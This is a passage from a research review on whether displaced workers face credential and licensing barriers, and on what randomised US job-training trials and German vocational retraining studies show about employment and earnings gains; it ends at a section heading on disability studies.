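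Holmes's design has other limits. His estimate of the effect of declining routine work rests on only five periods, which also differed in other ways. The steepest fall, for example, came during the boom of the late 1980s, and people change jobs more in booms anyway. Some of the occupations he counts as routine shrank for reasons other than computers. Textile work, for example, also lost jobs to imports. He also counts a move into a profession that requires a licence the same as any other professional move, so the results don't show whether lacking a formal qualification kept anyone out.

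Among men without qualifications, a 10 percent decline in routine jobs led only about 1 percent more to leave routine work for another occupation, and among men with school exams about 2.5 percent more. Holmes notes that these increases are far smaller than the decline in jobs. Much of the adjustment presumably came from fewer young people entering routine work and from older workers retiring or losing their jobs, which these estimates of occupational moves don't capture.

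### Degrees that employers ask for

Displaced workers can also face a credential barrier when they apply for jobs in their old occupation. In *Credentials gap and automation*, Liu (2026) compared the share of job adverts in 2013 that asked for a bachelor's degree with the share of people in the occupation who had one. The share of adverts was about 11 percentage points higher on average across 102 occupations, and 46 points higher for executive secretaries and executive administrative assistants. A secretary without a degree who loses her job may therefore not qualify for many of the advertised vacancies in her own occupation, even if she has done the work well for 20 years. The true difference is probably smaller, because online adverts tend to over-represent jobs for graduates.

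Liu mainly examined whether automation falls more heavily on occupations where employers ask for more education than the current workers have. Using Frey and Osborne's automation estimates, he found a weak positive relationship, which became statistically doubtful once he adjusted for pay, age, sex and race. He found no relationship for AI. He interprets the first result as employers automating work for which they can't find enough qualified people. The data can't support this, because they compare occupations at one moment and don't show which firms automated anything. They also don't follow individual workers, so they can't show where displaced people went.

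### Licensing, robots and children's incomes

The economists Vincent Geloso, Pradyot Sharma and Alicia Plemmons examined whether industrial robots did less damage to income mobility in states with less stringent licensing. They measured exposure to robots in about 600 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Geloso describes the study in *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor*, an August 2024 summary of their working paper.

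The outcome was the income mobility of children born in the 1980s, meaning how far their adult incomes depended on their parents' incomes. In *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States*, Berger and Engzell (2022) had already compared 722 local labour markets and found significantly less upward mobility where robots were more common, especially among boys from low-income households. They traced the effect to the places where the children grew up.

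According to Geloso, lighter licensing offset 49 to 85 percent of the harm robots did to poor children's position in the national income ranking. If a given number of robots lowered their position by 2 points in a state with strict licensing, the same number would lower it by 0.3 to 1 point in a state with light licensing.

The R Street Institute later put the figure at more than 90 percent, apparently for the same research, and described the outcome as workers' ability to move up the income ladder. That misreads the research, which measured the next generation's incomes and didn't follow any displaced worker into a new job. The two figures may differ because the paper was revised or because they use different measures of mobility. The range in Geloso's own summary is also wide, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

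Geloso proposes that licences kept displaced workers out of jobs similar to their old ones, and that the lost income harmed their children. This is plausible, and Jackson's finding that licensing reduces entry supports the first step. But licensing could also have affected the children directly, by making it harder for them to enter licensed occupations as adults. In that case the result would be weak evidence about whether their parents could change occupation.

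The larger problem is that states with light licensing differ from other states in many ways. Geloso illustrates his argument with two imaginary islands, one with strict hiring and firing laws, high minimum wages, closed-shop unions, costly licensing and high taxes on labour, and one with none of these. Real states often combine such policies too, so a comparison of states with strict and light licensing can also pick up the effects of the other policies. States also differ in their schools, industries and urban segregation, which may all affect children's prospects. And because states write most licensing rules, the 600 areas provide only about 50 separate licensing regimes to compare, which makes it much easier to mistake an unrelated difference between states for an effect of licensing.

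Data on individual families would be a better test. *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) linked Swedish parents to their children in registers covering 1985 to 2019. It compared matched parents whose occupations and industries differed in their exposure to robots in the 1990s, and followed the children for up to thirty years. Adding each parent's qualifications and later occupations to data like these would let researchers check whether the children did better when their parents had been free to enter similar work.

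### What each study records

| Study | Automation | Credentials | Worker's own move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | AI exposure and forecast decline of the old occupation | Level of education, used only as an adjustment | Yes, over one year |
| Petrova and colleagues | Robots | Not separated in the averages above | Yes, from résumés |
| Holmes | National decline in routine jobs | Level of qualification, without subject or licence | Yes, over four or five years |
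| Liu | Estimates of what technology could do | Degrees that adverts ask for and workers hold | No |
| Geloso, Sharma and Plemmons | Local exposure to robots | Strictness of state licensing | No, children's later incomes |

No row combines a direct measure of automation, the document a worker held or lacked, and the job that worker took. The household survey that Song and colleagues used could fill part of this gap because it also covers licences and certifications. About 6,400 people in their sample had left declining occupations, and roughly 1,800 of those had moved into growing ones. Researchers could check how many of the 1,800 entered licensed work and whether they already had the licence before they moved.

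Even then, researchers would see only the people who got into an occupation. A clerk who applied to a hospital, learned that she needed a licence and took a job in a shop would look the same in the records as a clerk who had always wanted to work in a shop. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of the jobs people sought and the reasons employers gave for rejecting them.

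## Randomised trials of job training

Career records show which occupations people entered, but not which ones they would have entered with more training. Comparing trainees with people who never trained doesn't reveal this either, since trainees may be more ambitious to begin with. Many adults also sign up just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low and likely to recover. If a trainee's pay rises from $15,000 to $25,000 over two years, much of that rise might have come without the course. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a lottery to decide who gets a place.

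### How a training lottery works

Suppose 400 displaced clerks apply for 200 places on a course. A computer picks 200 of them at random to be offered a place. The other 200 form the control group, who can't join this course but may look for work or training elsewhere. Because chance alone decides who gets an offer, the groups should be alike on average in age, savings, motivation and everything else that affects pay. If those offered a place later earn an average of $31,400 a year and the control group earns $30,000, the effect of the offer is $1,400, give or take sampling error.

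The effect of taking the course is larger, because some people turn the offer down and some in the control group find similar training. If 80 percent of those with an offer train and 10 percent of the control group do, the offer has raised training by 70 percentage points, and

effect of taking the course = effect of the offer / difference in the share who train = $1,400 / 0.7 = $2,000

The formula assumes that the offer affects the earnings only of people whose training it changes. A government deciding whether to fund places needs to know the effect of the offer, since it can't make people attend, while a clerk deciding whether to attend needs to know the effect of the course.

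In the best-known trials, the effect of being offered training is usually close to the effect of attending it. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 37 American trials that ran between 2000 and 2019. In four of the main evaluations, between 93 and 96 percent of people offered training took it up. The lowest rate the paper cites is 76 percent, for a version of the Year Up programme run in community colleges. At that rate, an offer effect of $3,000 would mean an effect of about $3,950 for those who attended, if nobody in the control group found an equivalent course.

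People in control groups find other training, so a trial compares a programme with whatever else is available locally. If the alternatives are good, even an excellent course may have a small measured effect.

### What the average programme achieves

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, combined 56 randomised American studies in *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (2026). Work Shift, a news outlet that covers education and work, reports that the programmes lasted about six months on average. They mostly prepared low-income and young jobseekers for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. The review leaves out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools. Claude Opus, an AI model, extracted the details and results of each study.

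According to Anthropic, which published the review, each offer of a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Work Shift gives slightly lower figures of about two points and $800. Most of the earnings gain probably comes from more people having a job. If a typical job pays $30,000, an extra 2.5 points of employment adds $750 a year to average earnings, leaving only about $250 of the $1,000 for better pay.

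Anthropic also reports that the programmes roughly break even overall, and that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. In outline, trainees gain their extra earnings, minus the extra tax they pay and the benefits they lose, while the government gains that tax and those savings, minus the $13,000 cost. Tax and benefits cancel out when these gains are added together, so society breaks even if the extra earnings are worth about $13,000 over the rest of the trainee's career. In that case, if the government recovers $7,000 of the cost, taxpayers are $6,000 worse off and trainees $6,000 better off.

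At $1,000 a year, the extra earnings take 13 years to reach $13,000, or about 17 years with a 3 percent discount rate. Whether the training breaks even therefore depends heavily on how long the gain lasts, and few trials follow people for that long. The gain is unlikely to last long enough for trainees near retirement. This calculation leaves out any losses to jobseekers who would otherwise have got the trainees' jobs.

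Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic develops AI and would presumably have preferred a more optimistic conclusion, so this one is a little more credible.

Large public schemes have not done better. Work Shift notes that an evaluation of Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, found essentially no impact. In November 2016 the US Department of Labor released the results of a trial of its main job-training programmes, which serve displaced workers as well as low-income adults. According to *Federal Job Training Fails Again* (Muhlhausen, 2017), a Heritage Foundation report, the training did little to raise earnings and seldom led to work in the intended occupation. The Heritage Foundation is generally sceptical of federal spending, but the result is close to Roodman and Massenkoff's average.

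### Other reviews of training

Two reviews with wider coverage also found modest gains, though one found that they grow with time.

| Review | Coverage | Design of the studies | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Massenkoff | 56 American studies of job training | All randomised | +2 to 3 points per place offered |
| Busso and colleagues | 40 training programmes in many countries | Randomised and other designs | +2.6 points |
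| Card and colleagues | 207 studies of training, job-search help and job subsidies | Randomised and other designs | +1 to 3 points within a year of the programme, 3 to 5 after one to two years, 5 to 12 later |

Busso, Cristia and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to approximate displaced workers by leaving out programmes for first-time jobseekers, job-search help and wage subsidies. Besides the 2.6-point rise in the chance of finding a job, they found that wages rose by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is small relative to the spread of pay. Their sample still differs from displaced clerks because it includes a nine-day course in communication and teamwork for young women in Jordan and a programme for disadvantaged young people in the Dominican Republic.

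Programmes run by private providers raised employment, while those run by public providers on average did not. Courses with an internship did slightly better than classroom courses, but that difference could be due to chance. Courses of under 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time study, raised employment by 3 percentage points, while the effect of longer courses was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most licences that require substantial training need these longer courses, including practical nursing, which takes about a year. But few of the 40 programmes were long, and the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between them, so this is weak evidence that long courses fail.

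Card, Kluve and Weber (*What Works?*, 2015) found that training has larger average effects in the medium and long run than in the first year after it ends. This pattern fits courses with a large lock-in effect, whose participants need time to make up for work lost during training. They compare a long-run gain of 5 to 10 percentage points with the gap in employment rates between American men with a two- or three-year community college degree and those who only finished high school, which is about 10 points.

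Card and colleagues may have found larger effects than Roodman and Massenkoff partly because over half of their estimates come from Germany, Denmark, Sweden and France, where programmes and benefit systems differ from American ones. Method is probably not the main reason, because Card and colleagues found similar average effects in randomised and other studies. Estimates of the effect on people who attended a course also tend to be larger than estimates of the effect of being offered one.

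The gains do not always grow over time either. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, counted the results of 28 studies of vocational and skills training. Effects on employment were clearly positive in 53 percent of estimates for the first year, 58 percent for the second and 45 percent after that. For earnings, the shares were 29, 52 and 38 percent. Almost none of the estimates were clearly negative. These shares depend on sample size, since a small trial can miss a real effect, but they show little sign that gains keep growing.

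### How sector programmes work

A few American sector programmes have raised earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, according to Work Shift. These short courses are designed with employers in one industry, screen applicants and place graduates in jobs there. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps in WorkAdvance, a trial that enrolled people at four American providers between 2011 and 2013.

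Providers first chose an industry with good pay and many vacancies, and worked with local employers to identify the occupations they needed to fill. They then screened applicants. Depending on the provider, applicants had to pass a drug test, show reading and maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, or have finished high school. Applicants also had to attend interviews and other sessions before enrolling, which probably put off the less motivated. The lottery came after the screening, so the control group had passed it too.

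Those who won a place had 5 to 12 days of preparation for work, followed by occupational training. The training lasted 15 weeks at Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains IT workers, and between 2 and 32 weeks elsewhere. Trainees worked towards an industry credential, usually a certification rather than a licence. Staff then helped them find a job in the industry and kept in touch with them and their employers.

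Katz and colleagues compare four evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in all. The table gives the effects of being offered training. The "Held a credential" column shows the share of people with a relevant credential at the follow-up survey, first without the offer and then with it.

| Trial | Industries | Course length | Held a credential | Earnings in year 2 | Later earnings |
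|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, from 2003, three providers | IT, health care, construction, manufacturing | 2 to about 20 weeks | About 45 points higher at Per Scholas | +29% | Per Scholas gains lasted a decade |
| WorkAdvance, from 2011, four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | 2 to 32 weeks | 8% → 54% at Per Scholas | +14% | +12% after six to seven years |
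| Year Up, from 2013, nine sites | IT, business, finance | One year, half of it an internship | 16% → 37% | +39% | +40% in year 3 |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | Health care | One to three years | 42% → 68% | Small fall, many still studying | Gains lasted through year 9 |

These gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, whereas the arithmetic suggests that the average programme's gains come mainly from more people working. Two years after the lottery, people offered WorkAdvance were more than twice as likely as the control group to work in the target industries.

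Chetty and colleagues measured the same programmes in tax records, which avoid the problem of people not answering surveys. Being offered Year Up raised pay by an average of $9,627 a year, in 2025 dollars, over the second to fifth years after enrolment. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between about $7,900 and $11,400. The gain was $8,747 for Per Scholas in 2005, but $2,004 for a Los Angeles scheme that gave welfare recipients subsidised jobs.

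### Attempts to copy them

Opening more short courses may not reproduce a pay gain of $9,000 a year. Anthropic reports that attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed. An early example involved the Center for Employment Training, a programme in San Jose, California, that raised young people's earnings in the 1980s. MDRC, a research organisation that runs trials of social programmes, studied copies of it in other places and graded them by how closely they followed the original. Even the most faithful copies didn't raise young people's employment or earnings over the four and a half years of the study.

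WorkAdvance tested whether a training model could be copied by having four providers follow it. Three of them raised earnings in the second year, by 12 to 26 percent. The largest gain was at Per Scholas, which had the most experience with this kind of programme. The fourth provider, St. Nick's Alliance, had little effect. General training experience evidently isn't enough, since St. Nick's had offered vocational training for ten years and still did worse than two providers that had essentially built their sector programmes for the trial.

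Results also vary within a single organisation. Chetty and colleagues used tax records for all American adults to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme, so that they could study sites and years that had no lottery. When they checked the method against the 37 trials, its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the trial results. They then applied it to Year Up's other years and cities.

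Year Up's effect on earnings rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, then fell to $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022. Between 2007 and 2022, it more than tripled in one city, from $3,781 to $13,247, but stayed at around $6,800 in another. The predictions have a typical error of about $2,100, which is too small to explain differences this large.

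The slow rise fits Work Shift's account of the Roodman and Massenkoff review, which says that it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills. That makes it hard to expand these programmes quickly during a wave of layoffs. Year Up needed about a decade to double its effect, and some sites never improved.

### Which part raises earnings

Sector programmes combine screening, training, a credential and introductions to employers, so a randomised trial of a programme measures only their combined effect. If the credential produces the earnings gains, a state could raise displaced workers' earnings cheaply by testing experienced people and certifying those who pass. But if the gains come from the introductions, a new certificate would help few of these workers.

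Selecting able applicants can't explain the gains by itself, because the control group passed the same screening. Screening may still help graduates, because the provider's recommendation can act as the signal that queueing theory describes. Employers know that Per Scholas has checked a graduate's skills and reliability, but they have no such assurance about an equally able member of the control group. Programmes that admit anyone might lose that advantage, even with the same teachers and lessons.

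There is some evidence that the training itself matters. Two WorkAdvance providers at first moved many people quickly into jobs, then shifted towards training them beforehand. According to Katz and colleagues, the pattern of gains before and after this change suggests that training was crucial and that screening and placement alone can't explain the results. They rightly call the evidence suggestive, since both providers were new to the model and later trainees may have joined better-run programmes.

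The evidence for placement is stronger, although it doesn't come from a lottery. Chetty and colleagues compared 271 combinations of Year Up site and enrolment year. The programme raised annual earnings by $3,040 where fewer than 31 percent of trainees had a full-time job in the target industry within four months of finishing, and by $10,163 where at least 80 percent did. Differences in teaching content are unlikely to explain the gap, since the curriculum is much the same everywhere. However, sites in booming cities might have both more placements and larger gains. Trainees who drop out also count as not placed, so the measure partly reflects how many people finish.

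Trainees can take what they gain to other employers. Within five years, 90 percent of Year Up participants had left the firm that first hired them, and those who moved still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted. Skills, a recognised credential or experience in a better-paid industry could each explain this, but a good first employer alone would not.

The credential can explain only part of the earnings gains. If it explained all of them, the whole gain would have to come from the extra people who obtained one. A Year Up offer raised the share with a relevant credential by 21 percentage points, so each additional credential would have to raise earnings by $9,627 / 0.21, or about $46,000 a year, which isn't believable for an entry-level certificate. For Per Scholas, where the share rose by about 45 points, the same calculation gives roughly $19,000, which is still very high.

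The results at St. Nick's support the same conclusion. Katz and colleagues report that every provider with data on credentials raised the share of people with relevant ones by at least 21 percentage points. St. Nick's trainees were therefore more likely to gain credentials, but their pay hardly rose. The certificates may have been worth little to local employers, but the case shows that a programme can close a credential gap without raising earnings much.

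None of the four sector evaluations randomised the credential separately from the rest of the programme. That would require assigning screened applicants by lottery to, say, the course and the exam, the exam alone, or only the introductions to employers. The Dominican programme in Busso and colleagues' review partly separated its components by giving some participants vocational training, soft-skills training and an internship, and others only the soft-skills training and the internship. Neither version clearly raised employment, and both included the internship, so the trial provides little evidence about vocational certificates.

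The test would be harder still with a licence, because people who had the training but no licence could not lawfully practise. Researchers could, however, randomly allow some experienced applicants to take a shorter course before the licensing exam, and compare their pass rates and later work with those of applicants who took the full course.

### Displaced workers and licensed jobs

Most people in these trials were not displaced mid-career workers. Year Up admits only people aged 18 to 24. The other sector programmes serve low-income adults, mostly black or Hispanic and without a degree, and most participants had no job when they applied. A 50-year-old clerk who earned $45,000 until her office closed might gain more or less from training than they did. She has a work record and may need less help with interviews, but she has more pay to regain. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff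 warn in their review that sector programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to regain their former pay. Card and colleagues found that labour market programmes had smaller effects on older workers than on others.

Most of the courses are also too short to lead to a licence that requires much training. A clerk can't become a practical nurse in 15 weeks, because the accredited course takes at least 12 months. Some participants instead trained for jobs such as nursing aide, which the German classification would put at the lowest of its four requirement levels. That may still be sensible for someone without work, but it doesn't take her to a higher level than her old job.

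Project QUEST comes closest to the clerk's case. It supports people through full-time community college courses, including associate's degrees in nursing, rather than teaching an occupation itself, so it can lead to a licensed occupation. Its students were mainly Hispanic women, and unlike most participants in the other programmes, many already had a job. The gains that lasted through the ninth year suggest that this kind of support can make long courses worthwhile. Katz and colleagues also mention Grosz (2020), who used admission lotteries for oversubscribed community college courses in fields such as nursing and found high returns to getting a place. Both results are encouraging about the whole route into nursing, but they cover the course and the licence together, so they can't show how much of the route an experienced applicant could skip.

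The jobs these programmes lead to may be less secure than they were. Year Up trains people for IT and business jobs, and Per Scholas for IT support. Language models can already do much of a help desk agent's work. Chetty and colleagues think the gains may last even as technology changes, because trainees who changed employer kept theirs. But most of those moves happened before AI was much use in IT support, and moving between firms in an industry is easier than leaving an industry that has stopped hiring.

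The trials' small scale is a further problem. *What Works at Scale?* examined recent trials of workforce programmes and found that most were small, used non-random samples and took place in the largest urban areas. The samples for individual providers in Katz and colleagues' comparison ranged from 328 to 698 people, roughly half of them in the control group. Card and colleagues add that nearly all evaluations compare trainees with non-trainees and ignore effects on everyone else. Training 200 IT technicians in New York would hardly affect other applicants, but if 200,000 displaced workers trained for the same occupation, they would run into the crowding that Levy Yeyati models, and the trials' earnings gains would no longer be a good guide to theirs.

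## German retraining that ends in a recognised vocational qualification

Germany pays for much longer courses than most of those in the randomised trials. In full vocational retraining (*Umschulung*), an unemployed adult spends about two years learning a new occupation and earns the same certificate as someone who served an apprenticeship in it. Evaluations of these courses are the most direct evidence on what happens when jobless workers gain a qualification they lacked, although the workers also learn the skills of the occupation at the same time.

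### Who can retrain and who decides

Germany's Federal Employment Agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, funds the retraining courses for unemployed people. Its caseworkers follow the agency's *Förderung der beruflichen Weiterbildung* (2026), instructions that reproduce the law and took effect in January 2026.

To have a legal right to a funded course, workers must either have no vocational qualification that takes at least two years to earn, or have one but have spent more than four years in unskilled or semi-skilled work and therefore probably can't return to the occupation they trained for. Time spent unemployed, raising children or caring for a relative counts towards the four years. Applicants must also be suited to the new occupation, be likely to complete the course and improve their job prospects by doing so. People with no qualification normally need three years of work experience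 first, because the law gives ordinary apprenticeships priority, but caseworkers can waive this requirement for occupations that are short of workers.

A German industrial clerk who qualified at 20 and did office work until software replaced her at 45 has no legal right to a course, because she has a qualification and has used it throughout her career. She can still apply under a general rule that leaves the decision to her caseworker, who must first judge whether the Agency could place her in a job without training. Unemployment alone isn't a sufficient reason for training. If the caseworker agrees that she needs it, the Agency should refuse only for an important reason. The caseworker then weighs her abilities and preferences, the demand for labour and the cost. If she instead does unskilled shop work for more than four years, she can gain the legal right to a course.

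Before approving a course that leads to a qualification, the caseworker normally asks the Agency's psychologists to assess the applicant. A successful applicant receives a voucher, valid for up to three months, and chooses an accredited provider. Attendance then becomes compulsory and the Agency can penalise people who stay away, as Dauth and Lang (2017) explain in *Should the unemployed care for the elderly?*

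### Length, examination and income

Retraining usually takes a third less time than an apprenticeship, for example two years instead of three. According to a leaflet from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, this shortening has not been compulsory since July 2023. The leaflet also lists a preparation course of three to eight months for people who want to sit the final examination without the full training, which suits workers who already know the job.

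Trainees can learn at a training centre or inside a firm. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Allgemeine Hinweise* (2025), an information sheet on retraining in firms, explains that trainees on the shortened course usually join the second year of vocational school, while the firm teaches the practical work. The local chamber of commerce or crafts then examines them. Retraining normally takes two years, but Dauth and Lang report that retraining as an elderly care nurse normally takes three, although people with another care qualification or enough care experience can usually shorten this by a year.

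The Agency pays for fees, materials, travel and childcare. Trainees continue to receive unemployment benefit or basic income support, and those who were unemployed get an extra €150 a month. They also receive €1,000 for passing the intermediate examination and €1,500 for the final one. A Bundesagentur für Arbeit leaflet from May 2026 still lists both bonuses. Over a two-year course, the allowance and bonuses total €6,100.

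It isn't clear that the bonuses and monthly allowance persuade many people to start retraining. Kruppe (2023), in *Qualifikationsdefizite ausgleichen*, reports a June 2022 survey of jobless people aged 25 to 55 who had no vocational qualification. Only 13 percent had heard of the bonuses. About 71 percent could imagine taking a retraining course, and the share was the same whether or not the question mentioned the bonuses and allowance. A suitable occupation was rated very important to a course's appeal by 77 percent, and the allowance by 32 percent. Interest expressed in a survey may not lead to enrolment, since retraining would mean living on benefits for two years. Bernhard, Wolff and colleagues (2017), in the research overview *Arbeitsmarktpolitische Maßnahmen*, report that almost half of unemployed people didn't want to go without a wage for a long period.

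Retraining has also become harder to get for some jobless people. In July 2026 a new form of basic income support replaced the previous benefit for those who have no claim on unemployment insurance or have used it up. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Reform der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende tritt am 1. Juli 2026 in Kraft* (2026), the reform gives placement in a job or apprenticeship stronger priority over further training, but allows exceptions where training is more likely to lead to lasting work. Most newly displaced workers can draw unemployment insurance for about a year, so the change mainly affects people who have been out of work for longer.

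### How matching builds a comparison group

Places on German retraining courses are not assigned at random, so researchers use administrative records to construct a comparison group. These records list each person's age, sex, schooling and region, the dates of every insured job, and every spell on benefits or in a training programme.

Suppose a 36-year-old saleswoman in Leipzig starts retraining as a nurse in September 2004, after five months without work. A researcher looks for a woman with the same age, schooling, wage history and length of unemployment who didn't start a course that month. Exact matches are hard to find when there are dozens of characteristics to compare. So the researcher uses all the characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to start a course, which is called the propensity score, and pairs the saleswoman with someone whose score is close to hers. Bernhard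 and colleagues call such people "statistical twins". The estimated effect of retraining in a later year is the average difference in employment between trainees and their twins that year.

The method can only balance characteristics that the registers record. A caseworker who meets two women with identical records may offer the course to the one who seems more determined. She might have found work sooner anyway, in which case the estimated effect of the course is too high. Caseworkers judge motivation and aptitude, but Kleifgen and Lang (2022) include neither among the characteristics they describe in *Should I Train Or Should I Go?*. Kleifgen and Lang are therefore too confident when they write that, with such rich data, they can safely assume that no unrecorded trait affects both selection and later employment.

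The bias could also go the other way. Caseworkers are supposed to fund training for people they can't place without it, and some trainees have health problems that rule out their old occupation. Such people may have worse prospects than their records suggest. The records go back ten years, so lasting traits such as reliability should show up partly in past employment. Card and colleagues found that randomised and non-randomised studies give similar average effects, which is some further reassurance.

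Dauth and Lang's study compares people who start retraining in elderly care with similar people who haven't started such a course at that point. The estimate therefore compares starting now with not starting now. Some of the comparison group may train later, and if they qualify too, the estimated gain looks smaller.

### The depth of lock-in and the later gain

Kleifgen and Lang compared 4,367 people who started retraining in the third quarter of 2013 with 12,437 unemployed people who didn't. They used a machine-learning method similar to matching, which repeatedly splits the sample into groups of similar people, compares trainees with non-trainees within each group, and averages the results.

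One year after starting, trainees were 44 percentage points less likely to have a job than comparable jobseekers. The effect turned positive after three years, peaked at 16 points after four and was 13 points in the fifth. For people who started in other quarters of 2013 and 2014, the gain in the fifth year ranged from 8 to 15 points.

Kruppe and Lang (2014), in *Labour market effects of retraining for the unemployed*, found larger gains from earlier courses. After a period of strong lock-in, retraining raised women's chance of having a job by more than 20 percentage points, and men's by somewhat less. Labour market conditions may explain part of the difference between earlier and later courses. Kruppe and Lang's main sample started in 2004, and average German unemployment fell from 11.7 percent in 2005 to 6.4 percent in 2015. When jobs are scarce, lock-in is smaller and a qualification may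 bring a larger gain afterwards.

Even the smaller German gains are several times the 2 to 3 points that Roodman and Massenkoff found for American programmes. German courses last about four times as long and end in a certificate that employers nationwide recognise. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because German caseworkers choose people who are likely to finish, while the American estimates include people who turned their place down. Still, the German results are evidence against the idea that long courses fail, which Busso and colleagues' review left open because it covered few long programmes.

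It's much less clear whether the gains justify the public cost. Bernhard and colleagues say that Germany has hardly any systematic cost-benefit studies because reliable figures on the cost per participant are missing, and that few studies cover effects on the whole economy.

### Which occupations pay off

Kruppe's slides give Kruppe and Lang's estimates for several target occupations. The table compares people who started retraining in 2004 with similar unemployed people who didn't start retraining. "Personal care" means work such as hairdressing.

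| Trainees and target occupation | Number | Employment after 4 years | Employment after 7 years | Total earnings after 4 years | Total earnings after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, health care | 5,532 | +36.0 points | +29.8 points | −€200* | +€21,000 |
| Men, health care | 2,159 | +24.8 points | +21.9 points | −€7,800 | +€7,900 |
| Women, personal care | 534 | +3.3 points* | −3.4 points* | −€4,000 | −€5,600 |
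| Men, cooking | 517 | +7.4 points | +6.5 points | −€3,300 | −€2,000* |

*Possibly due to chance.

Women who retrained for health care had made up their lost wages after about four years. Men in health care were still €7,800 behind after four years, but they then gained about €5,200 a year on their counterparts and broke even about five and a half years after starting. Women in personal care had not caught up after seven years, despite also earning a full certificate. A recognised qualification therefore isn't enough to recover lost wages if the occupation pays badly or has few openings.

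Displaced workers usually draw unemployment insurance, and for them the early losses can be larger. Among people who started health care courses between 2005 and 2007, insured men had earned €15,200 less after four years than similar men who did not retrain, compared with €1,100 less for men on basic income support, a gap that could be due to chance. Insured men would have found work sooner without the course, so they gave up more wages by taking it. If they then also gained €5,200 a year, they would have needed almost seven years in total to break even. These figures count only wages. Trainees received benefits during the course, as did the men they were compared with while out of work, so the loss in household income was smaller.

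The table doesn't show what the same woman would gain by choosing nursing over hairdressing. Kruppe stresses that people who train for different occupations differ greatly even in observable characteristics, and caseworkers steer them towards particular courses. The hairdressing trainees might have dropped out of nursing training or done no better as nurses.

In the journal version of their paper, Kruppe and Lang (2018) found that women gained more than men even when both trained for the same occupation, so women's preference for health care courses can't fully explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that jobless women who didn't retrain earned very little, which would also explain why women who trained in health care lost almost nothing over the first four years. Caseworkers are told to pick occupations with high demand, but Kruppe and Lang argue that the programme would be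 more effective with an individual assessment of which occupation suits each trainee, based on the trainee's preferences and aptitudes and the occupation's working conditions.

### Whether graduates work at the level they trained for

Grunau and Lang (2020), in *Retraining for the unemployed and the quality of the job match*, used administrative data to check whether workers who retrain go back to the same kind of job as before. They found that people who had retrained were more likely to work in the occupation they had trained for and to hold a job that required their level of education. They also earned more.

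Some of this follows automatically because retrained people are more likely to have a job at all. Grunau and Lang therefore repeated the analysis for people who would have found work with or without retraining. Nobody can observe who those people are, because each person either retrained or didn't, so restricting the analysis to them requires further assumptions.

Kleifgen and Lang measured job level differently, counting a move as upward if, for example, someone went from an unskilled to a specialist position. Retraining raised the share of people making an upward move by 9 percentage points. Over the full five years, trainees and non-trainees were about equally likely to have found at least one job, but the first job trainees found was more often a step up, by about the same 9 points. Higher employment alone therefore can't explain the gain.

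Retraining also lowered the share of people who moved at least 50 kilometres away by almost 2 percentage points, in a sample where 8.5 percent did so. The Agency chooses target occupations partly by local demand, so trainees have less need to leave. Kleifgen and Lang add that some people might be better off with help to move to a region where employers want their existing skills, which would avoid both the course and the lock-in.

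About 79 percent of the trainees in Kleifgen and Lang's sample already had a vocational qualification, and 44 percent had last worked in an unskilled job. Many had presumably lost touch with their old occupation or could no longer do it because of their health. They are more like displaced skilled workers than one would expect in a programme aimed mainly at people without any qualification. But Kleifgen and Lang don't record why people lost their last job, so their results don't show what happens to someone whose occupation has disappeared.

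### Retraining for elderly care

Elderly care is a clear German example of a shortage of qualified workers alongside a surplus of workers who lack the qualification. In 2013 there were 37 unemployed elderly care nurses for every 100 nurse vacancies, but 715 unemployed care helpers for every 100 helper vacancies. Both groups work with the same patients, often in the same homes, but qualified nurses have completed three years of training and hold a certificate, while helpers have taken a course of up to a year or none.

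The Employment Agency responded by moving money from helper courses to nursing courses. By the 2013/14 school year, one in four trainees in elderly care had been unemployed and was on a retraining course. Dauth and Lang studied unemployed people who began training in elderly care between 2003 and 2015, and followed the earliest for up to eleven and a half years. Some took the full retraining, and others took courses lasting weeks or months, which teach skills such as caring for patients with dementia.

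Both kinds of course substantially improved people's long-term chances of having a job, and a large, steady share of those who found work stayed in the care sector. Women on unemployment insurance gained most. IAB's *Arbeitsmarkteffekte von Umschulungen im Bereich der Altenpflege* (2015) had also found that elderly care retraining begun between 2004 and 2007 strongly improved employment and lowered the risk of unemployment.

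Many of the jobs that retrained workers found were part-time, and only some groups of those in work earned higher wages than similar employed people who hadn't trained. An office clerk who retrained as an elderly care nurse would probably have had steadier work than if she had kept applying for office jobs, but not necessarily better pay. Dauth and Lang describe care work as having tough conditions and high turnover, which helps to explain the vacancies.

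Retraining as a nurse can be done in stages. A care helper's certificate shortens the later nursing course, so someone unsure about the work can try it for a year before committing to the rest. In most other occupations, a trainee who stops halfway leaves without a certificate unless the course is made up of certified modules.

### The study of people with disabilities

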